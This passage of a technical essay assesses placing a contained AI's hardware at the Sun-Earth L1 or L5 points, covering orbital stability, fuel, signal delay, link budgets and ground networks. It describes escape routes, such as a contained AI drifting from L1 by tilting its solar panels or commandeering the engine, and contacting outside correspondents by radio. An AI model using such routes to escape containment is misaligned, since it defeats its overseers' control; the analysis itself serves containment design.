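The left side is the Sun's pull minus the Earth's. The right side is the inward pull that keeps an object on a circle of radius R − r with a period of one year. Because r is much smaller than R, the Sun's pull is close to (GM/R²)(1 + 2r/R), and the right side equals (GM/R²)(1 − r/R). Subtracting one from the other leaves

3GMr/R³ = Gm/r², and therefore r = R × ∛(m/3M)

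The Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, so m/3M is one millionth and its cube root is one hundredth. L1 is therefore a hundredth of the way to the Sun, or about 1.5 million km from Earth. The Sun pulls about 2% harder there than at the Earth's distance, while a one-year orbit on the smaller circle requires 1% less pull. The Earth's pull at L1 is 3% of the Sun's and acts in the opposite direction, so it cancels the excess.

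### How quickly errors grow at L1

If a spacecraft at L1 moves slightly towards the Sun, the Sun's pull strengthens, the Earth's weakens, and the spacecraft keeps moving towards the Sun. If it moves slightly towards the Earth, the Earth's pull strengthens, the Sun's weakens, and it keeps moving towards the Earth. Forces pull it back when it moves sideways or up and down, so it is balanced like a ball on a saddle.

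Cornish calculates that small errors at L1 grow at √(1 + 2√7), or about 2.5, times the rate at which the frame turns, so they grow by a factor of e every 23 days. The table shows how an uncorrected error of 1 km grows.

| Days without correction | Size of the error |
|---|---|
| 23 | 2.7 km |
| 46 | 7.4 km |
| 115 | 150 km |
| 230 | 22,000 km |
| 322 | 1.2 million km |

The last figure is only a rough guide because the formula assumes that the error is small compared with the distance to Earth. The table also assumes that all of the initial error is the kind that grows.

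Errors in speed matter even more. A push of 1 centimetre per second towards the Sun causes an error of about 9 km, which grows to nearly 200,000 km after 230 days. About 100 grams of gas leaking from one side of a 5-tonne machine would give it such a push.

### Halo orbits

Spacecraft stationed at L1 circle it at a distance of hundreds of thousands of kilometres. Seen from Earth, a spacecraft at the exact point would be right in front of the Sun, and any antenna pointed at it would also pick up the Sun's strong radio noise. Mission planners therefore keep a minimum angle between the spacecraft and the Sun, as seen from Earth. The minimum is 4 degrees for DSCOVR, an American space weather satellite, according to *Lissajous Orbit Control for the Deep Space Climate Observatory*, and 4.5 degrees for SOHO, a European and American solar observatory. At the distance of L1, 4.5 degrees is about 118,000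 km.

SOHO follows a halo orbit, a closed loop that looks from Earth like a ring around the Sun. According to Petersen and Brown's *End of Life Disposal for Three Libration Point Missions*, the orbit extends 667,000 km to either side of L1, 206,000 km towards and away from the Sun, and 120,000 km above and below the plane of the Earth's orbit. One circuit takes about 178 days.

In a halo orbit, the sideways and vertical motions take the same time, so the path repeats. In smaller orbits the two periods usually differ slightly, at about 175 and 181 days. This produces a Lissajous orbit, a loop that slowly changes shape and flattens into a line across the face of the Sun about every seven years. DSCOVR is in such an orbit, and its operators fired the engine twice in the summer of 2021 to keep it out of the noisy zone. a.i. solutions' *How did DSCOVR transfer from the collapsing phase into the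 expansion phase* reports that this saved 31 kg of fuel and that no more burns for this purpose would be needed until 2026 or 2027.

### Station-keeping in practice

Halo and Lissajous orbits are as unstable as L1 itself, so spacecraft in them need station-keeping, small engine firings that hold them in orbit. Roberts's *Long Term Missions at the Sun-Earth Libration Point L1* describes how this works for SOHO and two American probes, ACE and Wind. Each fires its thrusters along the line to the Sun about once every three months. The corrections add up to around 1 metre per second a year for ACE and Wind, and much less for SOHO. The velocity change needed for a correction doubles with every 16 days since the last one.

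These corrections use very little fuel. To change a spacecraft's speed by Δv, an engine burns a fraction 1 − e^(−Δv/u) of the spacecraft's mass, where u is the exhaust speed. ACE's thrusters expel exhaust at about 2.2 km per second, so a correction of 1 metre per second uses 0.045% of the mass. A 5-tonne machine would need a little over 2 kg of fuel a year.

Missing a correction makes the next one much larger. Suppose a machine normally needs a correction of 0.25 metres per second every three months. If it skips one, the next must be about 12 metres per second, as much as it would normally use in twelve years. If it skips two in a row, the formula gives about 600 metres per second, by which time the machine has in effect left L1.

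SOHO came close to this. Its controllers lost contact in June 1998 and did not hear from it for almost six weeks. All three of its gyroscopes, which sense rotation, later failed, and Petersen and Brown report that engineers had to rewrite the onboard system that controls which way the spacecraft points. SOHO can turn itself back towards the Sun after a mishap, according to ESA's *Mission Operations*, but people on the ground maintain its orbit.

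A contained machine at L1 would need similar help, including a way for its owners to replace the steering software from Earth. The steering computer would therefore need a radio link. If the AI could reach that computer, it could use both the radio link and the engine, so the AI's computer and the steering computer should have no data connection.

### Why L5 is stable

In the rotating frame, a potential map adds up the effects of gravity and the centrifugal force, and objects tend to slide from high places to low ones. L5 is at the top of a hill on this map and would be unstable without the Coriolis force. As an object slides away from L5, it gains speed, and the Coriolis force turns its path until it circles the hilltop instead of running down the slope. Cornish compares this to a hurricane, where air rushing towards low pressure turns and begins to circle. The Coriolis force also acts at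 L1, but there it is too weak to overcome the pull along the line between the Sun and the Earth.

The explanation is different outside the rotating frame. If a machine at L5 drifts forward along the orbit, it gets closer to the Earth, which pulls it forward more strongly. This lifts it into a larger orbit that takes slightly more than a year, so it falls back. If it drifts too far back, the opposite happens, and it drops into a smaller, faster orbit and catches up.

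The Coriolis force is strong enough only if the larger body outweighs the smaller by a factor of about 25. The Sun has about 333,000 times the Earth's mass, so L4 and L5 easily qualify. University of Texas' *Stability of Lagrange points* derives the condition from an equation for small movements around these points:

Γ² + Γ + (27/4) μ(1 − μ) = 0

Here μ is the Earth's share of the combined mass, about three millionths, and Γ is the square of the growth rate, with time measured so that the frame turns one radian per unit. Both solutions are negative, so errors oscillate instead of growing. One solution, close to −1, gives a loop that takes about a year, like that of any planet on a slightly oval orbit. The other, about −27μ/4, gives a slow drift back and forth along the Earth's orbit, with a period of 1/√(27μ/4), or about 220, years.

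A machine that arrives at L5 travelling 1 metre per second too fast along its orbit initially drifts away at about 95,000 km a year. It then slows down and turns back after 55 years, about 3.3 million km from L5. At L1, an error of that size would carry the machine away within months.

This calculation leaves out the other planets. University of Texas concludes that an object can stay near L4 or L5 indefinitely, but other planets, particularly Venus, disturb such orbits. The best evidence comes from two asteroids that astronomers have found near the Earth's L4 point. They expect one of them, 2020 XL5, to remain there for at least 4,000 years. They know of none that circles L5, but the mathematics is the same for both points. A machine left at L5 should therefore stay there far longer than its electronics would work, provided it arrived with only a small error in speed.

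### STEREO, Vigil and the journey to L5

Several spacecraft have passed through the L5 region, but none has stopped there. NASA's twin STEREO probes, which observe the Sun, reached L4 and L5 in September and October 2009, after one had pulled ahead of the Earth and the other had fallen behind. On the way, the STEREO team used the probes' cameras to look for asteroids left over from Theia, a hypothetical planet that may have collided with the young Earth and formed the Moon. By April 2009, the team had found none, though both probes were still on the outskirts of the regions, which are some 50 million km wide. An L5 without asteroids would suit containment, because an AI there would have no raw materials nearby.

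A spacecraft left to drift slowly away from the Earth needs no engine burn to stop and no station-keeping, but it eventually returns. The faster STEREO probe gained a full lap on the Earth and passed it in August 2023, less than 17 years after launch.

The first spacecraft to stay at L5 should be Vigil, a solar storm monitor that the European Space Agency (ESA) plans to launch in 2031. It will watch the side of the Sun that is about to turn towards the Earth. ESA (2024) signed a €340 million contract for it with Airbus in May 2024, and Antwerp Space (2026) began developing the spacecraft's communication system in April 2026. UK Solar Physics' *Save the Date* (2026) announces the first workshop for future users of Vigil's data, in February 2027.

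According to ESA's *Vigil mission overview* (2024), Vigil will be operational 21 months after launch, but *ESA Vigil*, a British government page, gives a cruise of three years. Neither page explains the difference.

Renk (2024), in *Vigil*, explains why only certain travel times are practical. The Earth covers 60 degrees in two months, so a spacecraft bound for L5 has to fall two months behind it. The spacecraft can leave on a slightly larger orbit that takes 14 months, returning to its starting point two months after the Earth does. It can also spread the delay over two or three circuits. Either way, it must then fire its engine to match the speed of an object at L5.

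The table gives approximate values for these simple routes, assuming circular orbits for the Earth and L5 and thrusters as efficient as ACE's.

| Circuits of the Sun | Travel time | Burn on arrival | Share of mass burned as fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 months | 1.4 km/s | 47% |
| 2 | 26 months | 0.8 km/s | 29% |
| 3 | 38 months | 0.5 km/s | 21% |

Renk treats such routes as a first guess and adds that a final orbit tilted out of Earth's orbital plane can save a significant amount of fuel. More efficient engines would also save fuel.

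L1 is much easier to reach than L5. DSCOVR and India's Aditya-L1 each took about four months to get there, and LISA Pathfinder, a European test mission, took only seven weeks. Most of the extra fuel needed for L5 is for stopping there. The launch adds little, since a rocket leaving low Earth orbit has to provide less than 0.1 km per second more for the 14-month route to L5 than to barely escape the Earth.

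Vigil will have a total mass of 2,500 kg, including 1,300 kg of fuel. In the plan Renk describes, it uses some of this fuel before it leaves for L5. It shares a rocket with a larger satellite, and the shared launch puts it on an orbit pointing the wrong way. It then has to climb to the region of L1 with its own engine and cross to L2 before it can set off.

### Zhang's argument for L4 and L5

Zhang (2026) proposes building AI data centres at Lagrange points and chooses L4 and L5 mainly for their stability. The first machines would run finished models at the Earth-Moon L4 and L5 points, where signals take about 1.3 seconds to reach the Earth. Later ones would train new models at the Sun-Earth points. Zhang rejects L1 and L2 because station-keeping there takes fuel in proportion to a structure's mass, which would be "prohibitive" for very large structures.

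The fuel needed for station-keeping at L1 grows in proportion to a machine's mass, but the amount is manageable. At 1 metre per second a year, fifty years of station-keeping would take about 2% of the mass. Stopping at L5 after the 26-month journey would take 29%. Both percentages stay the same for a larger structure, so size does not change the comparison. On fuel alone, L1 is the better choice for any machine not meant to last many centuries.

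Zhang's other argument, that L4 and L5 provide "passive safety" because hardware there stays in place even if its power or engines fail, is much stronger. This is correct for the Sun-Earth points, though Zhang's explanations of why are incompatible. Zhang correctly calls the points potential "maxima" in one passage but calls them potential "wells" in another.

The claim is doubtful for the Earth-Moon points, where Zhang would start. The Earth is about 81 times as massive as the Moon, which meets the condition of a ratio above 25, but that condition applies only when no third large body interferes. The Sun's gravity disturbs these orbits considerably. Zhang's control procedure fires engines against the Sun's pull whenever a machine has moved too far, so the arrangement is not fully passive. The procedure also adds up the gravity of the Earth, the Moon and the Sun but omits the rotation of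 the frame, without which the forces would not balance at L4 or L5.

Passive safety matters more for containment than for Zhang's purpose. If a commercial data centre's engines failed, its operators would lose money, but they would not need it to stay in a particular place after abandoning it.

### What the orbit means for containment

To stay at L1, a machine needs a working engine and guidance from someone who can be trusted. If either fails, a small difference in speed determines whether the machine falls back towards the Earth and the Moon, where its signals would be easier to pick up, or escapes into its own orbit around the Sun.

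Owners who wanted to abandon the machine would need to push it towards the Sun. Petersen and Brown simulated this for SOHO, ACE and Wind. A push of 20 centimetres per second was enough to start the departure, and a little over a year later the spacecraft were roughly 27 to 38 million km from Earth. Each would then need a second burn to make a return unlikely. In simulations covering 200 years, a second burn of 15 metres per second reduced SOHO's chance of coming back within 1.5 million km of Earth to less than 5%. No second burn they tested, up to 30 metres per second, ruled out a return. The operators would therefore have to keep control of the machine for about a year after deciding to abandon it.

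An AI that controlled the engine could leave L1 just as easily, and it might not even need the engine. Sunlight pushes slightly on anything it strikes. It would change the speed of a 5-tonne machine with 300 square metres of solar panels by about 2.4 centimetres per second each day. By tilting the panels 60 degrees, the AI would halve both the push and its own power supply, and the difference would add up to 20 centimetres per second in about 17 days. Ground stations can measure a spacecraft's speed to within a millimetre per second, so the owners would probably notice the change in time to correct it, but they could do so only if they still controlled the engine.

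At L5 the owners could leave the AI with no engine or fuel, because the stage that brings the machine to a stop could separate and fly away. To return to Earth in ten months, the machine would need a burn of about 2 km per second. With thrusters like ACE's, that burn would use well over half the machine's mass as fuel. Leaving the region around L5 would take a push of about 40 metres per second along its orbit, 200 times as much as at L1, and the machine would then drift for decades before it came near Earth.

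This stability applies only to the machine's position. While running, the machine still has to keep its panels facing the Sun and its antenna facing the Earth. Most spacecraft do this by speeding up or slowing down heavy internal wheels. The wheels gradually build up speed, and spacecraft usually fire small thrusters to slow them down. Zhang suggests using sunlight pressure instead, which would need no fuel but would give the control system some ability to steer. If pointing fails, the machine loses power and contact but stays near L5.

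A repair crew or a robot with spare parts would need at least 14 months to reach L5 on the simple routes, and so would anyone who wanted to steal the machine or help the AI. But L5 keeps its position relative to the Earth, so a visitor could leave at any time of year and would know roughly where to look. A dead machine might keep a readable copy of the AI in its memory long after its owners had stopped watching it, so they would need to erase the memory before they lost contact.

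## How distance limits communication

A visitor needs more than a year to reach L5, but a radio signal gets there in just over eight minutes. Empty space absorbs practically none of the signal, which weakens only because it spreads out. At a distance d, a signal sent equally in all directions covers a sphere with an area of 4πd², so doubling the distance leaves a receiver with a quarter of the power. Compared with a receiver 1 km away, the extra loss in decibels is

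20 × log₁₀(d / 1 km)

| Location | Distance from Earth | Extra loss compared with 1 km | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | 550 km | 54.8 dB | 0.002 seconds |
| The Moon | 384,000 km | 111.7 dB | 1.3 seconds |
| L1 | 1.5 million km | 123.5 dB | 5 seconds |
| L5 | 150 million km | 163.5 dB | 8.3 minutes |

A low orbit gives almost no isolation. Somebody with a 3-metre dish could in theory receive tens of megabits a second from an ordinary 0.1-watt Wi-Fi chip 550 km up. L1 is about four times as far away as the Moon, but a signal sent from there would be only 12 dB weaker than the same signal sent from the Moon.

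Moving the machine from L1 to L5 weakens signals between it and Earth by another 40 dB, because L5 is a hundred times as far from Earth. Metal walls with 40 dB of shielding would weaken stray signals by the same amount at L1, and they would be much easier to provide than a 14-month journey and the fuel to stop at L5.

### What the delay prevents

A larger antenna can make up for lost power, but nothing shortens the delay. A question sent from Earth and its answer take at least 10 seconds in total to travel to and from L1, and at least 16.6 minutes for L5. Even if both sides replied instantly, Earth and L5 could complete at most 86 exchanges a day.

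Ordinary internet software is designed for replies that arrive within a fraction of a second. Most of it uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), a set of rules for confirming that data has arrived. According to RFC Editor's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, a sender ends the connection if it cannot deliver its data within a set time, which is five minutes by default. With that default, a connection to L5 would always fail before the first confirmation came back. A connection to L1 would survive, but slowly. The original version of TCP sends at most 64 kilobytes before waiting for a confirmation, which limits the rate to about 52 kilobits a second from L1 and 525 bits a second from L5, however fast the radio is. Newer versions allow much more data to be in transit at once.

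Delay slows web pages more because loading one takes several exchanges in a row. The browser looks up the site's address, opens a connection, negotiates encryption and then requests the page. Those four round trips take 40 seconds from L1 and 66 minutes from L5, and the browser must then request dozens of other files for a modern page.

Engineers already know how to work around most of this. *An Architecture for IP in Deep Space* (Blanchet, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how to run internet protocols between planets. Relays store data for minutes, hours or days until the next link opens, and the programs at each end wait longer for replies. The draft reports that a common web client and a common web server worked well after basic changes to their settings, even when simulated delays reached days. QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP, fails with its default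 settings but can work once engineers adjust it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) also find that long delays and lost data severely degrade both TCP and QUIC. They propose splitting each connection at a proxy, an intermediate computer that handles the long-distance part differently while the data stays encrypted.

The delay prevents an AI at L5 from controlling anything on Earth in real time. The AI could not hold a telephone conversation or probe a network step by step at a useful speed. Access to websites would be slow, as Turchin noted for Mars, but the AI could request thousands of pages in one message or send a program to do the browsing. Over a link of 3 megabits a second, a 1-megabyte program would take about 3 seconds to send. It would arrive 8.3 minutes later and could then run at full speed on any computer whose owner allowed it.

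A ground station does not have to pass such data on. Blanchet suggests that operators might keep early deep-space networks separate from the internet with an air gap, mainly to stop attackers on Earth from reaching valuable spacecraft. The same gap would also help contain an AI, but it would be an ordinary one, in a building on Earth, with people and storage devices going in and out.

### A link budget for a stray signal

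A link budget adds up the gains and losses between a transmitter and a receiver to find how much data can get through. Suppose a machine at L5 contains a forgotten Wi-Fi chip that sends 0.1 watt equally in all directions at 2.4 GHz, and somebody on Earth points a 70-metre dish at it.

*810-005, Rev. E*, a handbook for users of NASA's Deep Space Network from around 2000, gives the gain of such a dish as 63.3 dB at 2,295 MHz. This means that the dish collects about two million times as much power as an ideal antenna that receives equally from all directions. A perfect collector would need an area of about 2,930 square metres to collect the same power, which is 76% of the dish's actual area. Calculating the amount of data takes four steps.

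1. At the Earth's distance, the signal has spread over a sphere of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres.
2. The dish collects 0.1 × 2,930 / (2.8 × 10²³), or about 10⁻²¹ watts.
3. Every receiver adds noise, which engineers express as a temperature T. Each bit needs at least kT ln 2 of energy to stand out from it, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. At 20 degrees above absolute zero (20 kelvin, or 20 K), this is 1.9 × 10⁻²² joules.
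4. Dividing the power by the energy per bit gives about 5.4 bits a second.

The third step uses a limit that the mathematician Claude Shannon derived in the 1940s, which real codes can approach but not exceed. At eight bits per character, 5.4 bits a second is about 40 characters a minute, so a 1,000-word letter would take roughly two and a half hours to send. From L1, the same chip could send up to 54 kilobits a second.

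### Adding a shield, or an antenna

A shield's loss adds to the loss from distance. The table gives the theoretical limits for the same 70-metre dish.

| Transmitter | From L1 | From L5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 watt, no shield | 54 kilobits a second | 5.4 bits a second |
| 0.1 watt behind 60 dB of shielding | One bit in 18 seconds | One bit in 2 days |
| 0.1 watt behind 100 dB of shielding | One bit in 2 days | One bit in 58 years |
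| 20 watts and a 3-metre dish, outside the shield | About 110 megabits a second | About 3 megabits a second |

Nobody could achieve the slowest rates in practice. Receiving one bit over two days would require a signal whose frequency stayed constant to about two parts in 10¹⁵ throughout. According to the handbook, the Deep Space Network's own transmitters are stable to five parts in 10¹⁵ over 1,000 seconds. The frequency of a good quartz clock in a computer varies by about one part in a billion, which spreads a 2.4 GHz signal over more than 2 Hz. Just detecting such a signal with confidence from L1, through 100 dB of shielding, would take more than 100,000 years. A shield that really provides 100 dB would prevent the chip from communicating from either location.

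The last row shows why this matters less than it seems. The transmitter is 200 times as powerful as the chip, and its dish, if 60% efficient, concentrates the signal about 3,400 times. Together these make up for 58 dB of loss, and because the dish is outside the shield, the signal also avoids the shield's 100 dB loss. The figures assume a radio channel 10 MHz wide, which limits the rate from L1. At 3 megabits a second, sending a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, from L5 would take about two days, compared with more than 3,000 years over the unshielded Wi-Fi chip.

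Spacecraft can communicate by laser as well as by radio. In April 2024, NASA's Psyche spacecraft used a laser to send 25 megabits a second from 226 million km away, about 1.5 times the distance to L5.

### Which assumptions matter most

The estimated data rate depends far more on assumptions about the transmitter than on those about the receiver. A 0.1-watt source is a working radio, and a computer without a radio emits much less. American rules limit a home computer's stray emissions above 960 MHz to a field of 500 microvolts per metre at 3 metres. A source that reached this limit in all directions would emit about 75 nanowatts. Even without a shield, this source could in theory send at most one bit every three days from L5, or one bit every 25 seconds from L1.

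If a thousand computers emitted the same wave exactly in step, their fields would add up, and the signal in one direction would be a million times as strong as that from one computer. This would almost make up for the missing radio chip, but it would require very precise timing across the whole cluster. The signal towards Earth from the 3-metre dish is almost a trillion times as strong as that from one computer emitting 75 nanowatts.

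The receiver matters less because the 70-metre dish is already close to the best available. Replacing it with a 3-metre dish and a good amateur receiver with 100 K of noise would cut the data rate by a factor of about 3,500. Quieter electronics could add little. *810-005, Rev. E* gives noise temperatures of 15 to 21 K for the standard receivers when the dish points almost straight up, rising to about 33 K when the Goldstone dish points just above the horizon. Part of this noise comes from the sky, including almost 3 K from the cosmic background, which no receiver design can remove. ITU (1994), a recommendation from the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use, notes that noise from the cosmic background and the galaxy starts to matter in systems below about 30 K.

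Frequency is a more practical obstacle. The handbook's receivers work from 2,270 to 2,300 MHz, so a 70-metre dish could not receive a Wi-Fi signal at 2.4 GHz without new equipment. Many radio telescopes cover a wider range of frequencies. A contained AI that controlled a tunable transmitter could also choose a frequency its correspondent could receive.

Working spacecraft send data much more slowly than the theoretical limit allows. NASA's Mars Global Surveyor had a transmitter of about 26 watts and a dish with a gain of 38.7 dB, and sent between 10 bits and 75 kilobits a second, according to the PDS Geosciences Node, an archive of planetary data. From Mars at its farthest, the calculation above would allow about 1.7 megabits a second to a 70-metre dish. Spacecraft designers leave a margin for bad weather, poor pointing and smaller dishes on the ground. A designer trying to prevent communication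 should use the theoretical limit, because the people at the other end may have better codes than a space agency and be willing to wait longer for data.

### The deep-space networks

Governments have the best equipment for communicating with distant spacecraft. NASA's Deep Space Network has sites at Goldstone in California, near Madrid and near Canberra. They are spaced about a third of the world apart, so that any distant spacecraft is in view of at least one of them. JPL's *Deep Space Network Capabilities* (2026) lists 16 dishes, including planned equipment. Three are 70 metres across and the rest are 34 metres. The European Space Agency, China, Japan, India and Russia also have dishes more than 30 metres across.

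These stations transmit even better than they receive, because they have plenty of electricity. According to *810-005, Rev. E*, a 70-metre dish with a 20-kilowatt transmitter produces a beam as strong as a non-directional source of about 35 gigawatts. At L5, a machine with a simple hand-sized antenna and an ordinary receiver with a noise temperature of 500 K could in theory receive about 40 kilobits a second from that beam, without needing a dish. The antenna would have to be outside the shield, because 100 dB of shielding would weaken an incoming signal as much as an outgoing one.

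The owners might struggle to get enough time on such a network. *NASA expands Deep Space Network with giant new dish in California desert* (Howell, 2026) describes NASA's network as increasingly strained, as the Artemis Moon programme and other missions add to demand. The new dish, a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone, joined the network in August (NASA, 2026). But the 70-metre antenna at the same site was damaged in 2025, and NASA did not finish investigating until June 2026 (Russell, 2026, *NASA Concludes Antenna Mishap Investigation, Releases Report*). In July, wildfires forced staff to evacuate the Madrid site (Spaceflight Now, 2026, *Critical NASA Deep Space ground station in Spain evacuated due to wildfires*).

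A network with so few sites is relatively easy to guard, and governments could agree to watch who uses the largest dishes. But the owners of a contained machine would also depend on those few sites. If one failed, they could lose contact for several hours a day. At L1, where the machine needs regular help with steering, a longer failure could let it drift out of its orbit.

Spacecraft far beyond L5 can still communicate with Earth. Spaceflight Now reports that all six antennas at Madrid have taken part in a test to receive data from Voyager 1, which is about 170 times as far away as L5. The probe has a transmitter of roughly 20 watts and a 3.7-metre dish, much like the one in the last row of the table.

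### The private team that commanded ISEE-3

In 2014 a private group took control of ISEE-3, a spacecraft that NASA had given up. NASA had launched it in 1978 to study the solar wind and later sent it to visit a comet. NASA ended routine contact in 1997, when the spacecraft was in an orbit around the Sun that would bring it back towards Earth in 2014. According to Physics Today's *Contact reestablished with ISEE-3 spacecraft* (2014), NASA did not want to pay to restore contact and gave the group the details it needed to communicate with the spacecraft.

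The project raised almost US$160,000 through crowdfunding and received offers of technical help and long-lost documents, according to The Conversation's *Space, the financial frontier*. NASA had scrapped the original transmitting equipment, so the team replaced it with a software radio, which can be programmed to produce signals that match an old system. The operators of the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico offered the use of its 305-metre dish. The team's company, Skycorp, and NASA signed their agreement on 21 May, according to Space College's *NASA Signs Space Act Agreement With ISEE-3 Reboot Project* (2014).

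Eight days later the team had two-way contact. Space College's *NASA Statement* (2014) describes how Arecibo sent a tone and then specific commands. The team switched both of the spacecraft's data units into a mode that reports the craft's condition at 512 bits a second, and stations in Germany, Kentucky and California also picked up the data, according to the project's announcement on NASA Watch. The Conversation reported that no group outside government had controlled a craft travelling between the planets before. In early July the team fired the thrusters to correct the spacecraft's spin. Later firings failed, apparently because the nitrogen that pushed fuel to the thrusters had leaked.

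The ISEE-3 case is good evidence that cost is a weak barrier and that a spacecraft can remain usable 17 years after its owners stop contacting it regularly. It is weaker evidence that a stranger could command one in secret. The team had NASA's cooperation, a published orbit and the largest dish in the Americas, which collapsed in 2020. ISEE-3 was also returning toward Earth and passed the Moon that August, so it was much closer than L5. Under its agreement with NASA, Skycorp needed the agency's authorization to command the spacecraft, but a hostile group that had worked out the commands by itself could have ignored this legal requirement.

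A modern machine could protect its steering computer from strangers by accepting only commands that carry a secret cryptographic code. The AI could still receive strangers' messages if its own computer had access to the antenna.

### The amateur who found IMAGE

Receiving signals from a spacecraft takes less equipment than sending it commands. On 20 January 2018 Scott Tilley, an amateur astronomer in British Columbia, found a signal from IMAGE, a NASA satellite that had been silent since December 2005. He was looking for Zuma, a secret American spacecraft lost that month, and had located dozens of secret or unlisted satellites in five years of searching, according to *Canadian Radio Amateur Finds Resurrected NASA Satellite* (2018) from ARRL, the American association for amateur radio.

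NASA's *A Detailed Timeline of The IMAGE Mission Recovery* explains how Tilley identified the satellite. The frequency of a satellite's signal shifts as it moves towards the listener and then away, like the pitch of a passing siren. Tilley compared the curve of this shift with the orbits in a public catalogue, and it matched IMAGE. The signal was one of the strongest Tilley had seen, and it was received on home equipment that Tilley described as "a coil of copper wire on his roof".

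NASA heard of the signal on 23 January and needed another week to be certain that it came from IMAGE, a satellite NASA had built. *NASA confirms re-discovered IMAGE satellite* (2018) reports that the agency used five antennas to check the signal. The old computers and operating systems no longer existed, and one engineer had to borrow a reader for 16-year-old tapes. Operators at an 18-metre dish in Maryland tried different settings for more than seven hours on the first day without success. On 30 January they read the satellite's identification number, 166.

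IMAGE is a mixed precedent for an owner who hopes that a lost machine will stay lost. Another astronomer, Cees Bassa, found the satellite's signal in recordings from as early as October 2016, so it had transmitted for 15 months before anybody reported it. But a hobbyist eventually discovered it while looking for something else. The difficulty of reading the data also gives little comfort, because IMAGE used a format that people had half forgotten, whereas an AI that wanted to be understood could send plain text in a simple code.

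Tilley's detection of IMAGE is also a weaker precedent for more distant spacecraft, because IMAGE never went more than about 46,000 km above the Earth. The same transmission would arrive about a thousand times weaker from L1 and ten million times weaker from L5, far too weak for Tilley's rooftop antenna. An amateur would need a dish on the ground and another on the spacecraft.

### Accidental and deliberate contact

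Accidental contact is unlikely from either L1 or L5. A Wi-Fi receiver needs a signal of about a picowatt. The 0.1-watt chip at L5 would deliver about two thousand trillion times less than that to a simple antenna on Earth, and at L1 about 200 billion times less. Even with 20 watts and a 3-metre dish, the machine's signal from L1 would be about 300,000 times too weak for a home router. Wi-Fi also requires an acknowledgement within a tiny fraction of a second, which is impossible at these distances, so extra power alone would not allow a normal exchange. Bostrom's worry that an AI might use stray radio waves to manipulate nearby devices does not apply at L1 or L5, since there are no such devices near the machine.

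A large dish is unlikely to find the machine by chance because its beam covers so little of the sky. At 2.3 GHz, the beam of a 70-metre dish is 0.12 degrees wide, and covering the sky would take almost four million such beams. At the distance of L1, the beam is only about 3,100 km across, while a halo orbit as large as SOHO's is more than 400 times as wide. A listener would need to know roughly where the machine was or search for it.

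Someone who did know could use a much smaller dish than 70 metres if the machine had an antenna and used it. With 20 watts and a 3-metre dish at each end, the theoretical limit from L5 to an amateur is about 1 kilobit, or over 100 characters of text, a second. From L1 it is about 10 megabits a second. In the other direction, a 100-watt transmitter on the amateur's dish could send about 1 kilobit a second to the machine's dish at L5. A real amateur would get lower rates, because these require good pointing and nearly perfect codes. Even at a hundredth of these rates, a page of text would take less than a second to send from L1 and less than an hour from L5.

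The owners could not limit the machine's beam to their own ground station. A 3-metre dish at 2.4 GHz produces a beam about 3 degrees wide, which would spread to about 8 million km between L5 and Earth, or 600 times the width of the planet. Everybody on the side of the Earth facing L5 could receive it. Encryption would hide the owners' messages from other listeners, provided that the AI did not control the encryption equipment. A laser beam would be narrower and exclude more listeners, but it would still cover a large area of the Earth.

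Distance reduces the possible correspondents from anybody with a phone to people who have a suitable dish, know where to point it and want to make contact. This much smaller group still includes several governments, universities and some hobbyists. Distance is a barrier only against a machine that has to rely on stray emissions. If the machine has its own transmitter and dish, whether it can reach willing correspondents depends on who controls the antenna.

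## Running and shielding a computer in deep space

Like the antenna, the solar panels and radiators have to sit outside a spacecraft's shield. They are much bigger than the antenna, and their size depends mainly on how much power the computer draws. The cluster considered earlier draws 100 MW. A computer drawing 1 MW could have seven or eight racks of current AI processors, with about 550 chips in total. They could not train a leading model in a reasonable time, but a single rack has enough memory to run a model with a trillion parameters.

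### Solar panels

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre of a panel that faces it. L5 gets the same amount, and L1 gets about 2% more. The best cells in common use on spacecraft turn about 30% of this into electricity, or roughly 410 watts per square metre, so generating 1 MW takes about 2,450 square metres of cells. Gaps between the cells and an allowance for ageing raise the total to between 2,500 and 3,000 square metres, equal to a square 50 to 55 metres on a side. The main solar arrays of the International Space Station cover a similar area, though their older cells produce much less power.

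Cheaper silicon cells need more area to produce the same power. SpaceX assumes about 250 watts per square metre for AI1, its first design for a data-centre satellite, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). At that rate, generating 1 MW would take 4,000 square metres of cells.

The Sun never sets at L1 or L5, so the machine needs batteries only for emergencies, such as losing its aim at the Sun.

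### Radiators

Practically all of the electricity becomes heat, and in a vacuum the heat can leave only as radiation. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a surface radiates

εσT⁴ watts per square metre

where T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity ε compares the surface with a perfect radiator, for which it would be 1. The size of the radiator follows in four steps.

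1. At 300 K (27 °C), a perfect surface radiates 459 watts per square metre.
2. A good radiator coating has an emissivity of about 0.9, which reduces this to 413 watts.
3. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so each square metre of panel sheds about 830 watts.
4. Shedding 1,000,000 watts therefore takes about 1,200 square metres of panel.

This calculation assumes that the whole radiator is at 300 K and leaves out heat from the pumps and nearby solar panels. It also leaves out sunlight, which is reasonable only if the radiator stays edge-on to the Sun. If one face turned towards the Sun and absorbed 20% of the light, the machine would need about 1,800 square metres of radiator. The sky's background radiation, at about 3 K, is negligible. In low Earth orbit, the heat Earth radiates would add as much as 200 watts per square metre to a face pointing straight down, but at L1 and L5 this is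 negligible too.

A hotter radiator can be much smaller. Tech Times reports that AI1 will have 110 square metres of radiator, designed for about 1,400 watts per square metre. If that figure counts both faces and the emissivity is 0.9, the radiator would be at about 342 K, or 69 °C. At that temperature, radiating 1 MW would take only about 710 square metres. But the chips have to be hotter than the coolant that carries their heat away, and heat shortens the life of electronics. The larger, cooler radiator may therefore be better for a machine that nobody can repair.

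SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists AI1's power as 70 kilowatts per tonne. At that ratio, a 1 MW machine would weigh about 14 tonnes, or about 20 tonnes with enough fuel to stop at L5 after the 26-month journey. Both weights are probably too low, because SpaceX designed AI1 to stay close to the Earth and the 70 kilowatts is a target for a satellite that has not flown.

### A cage with its equipment outside

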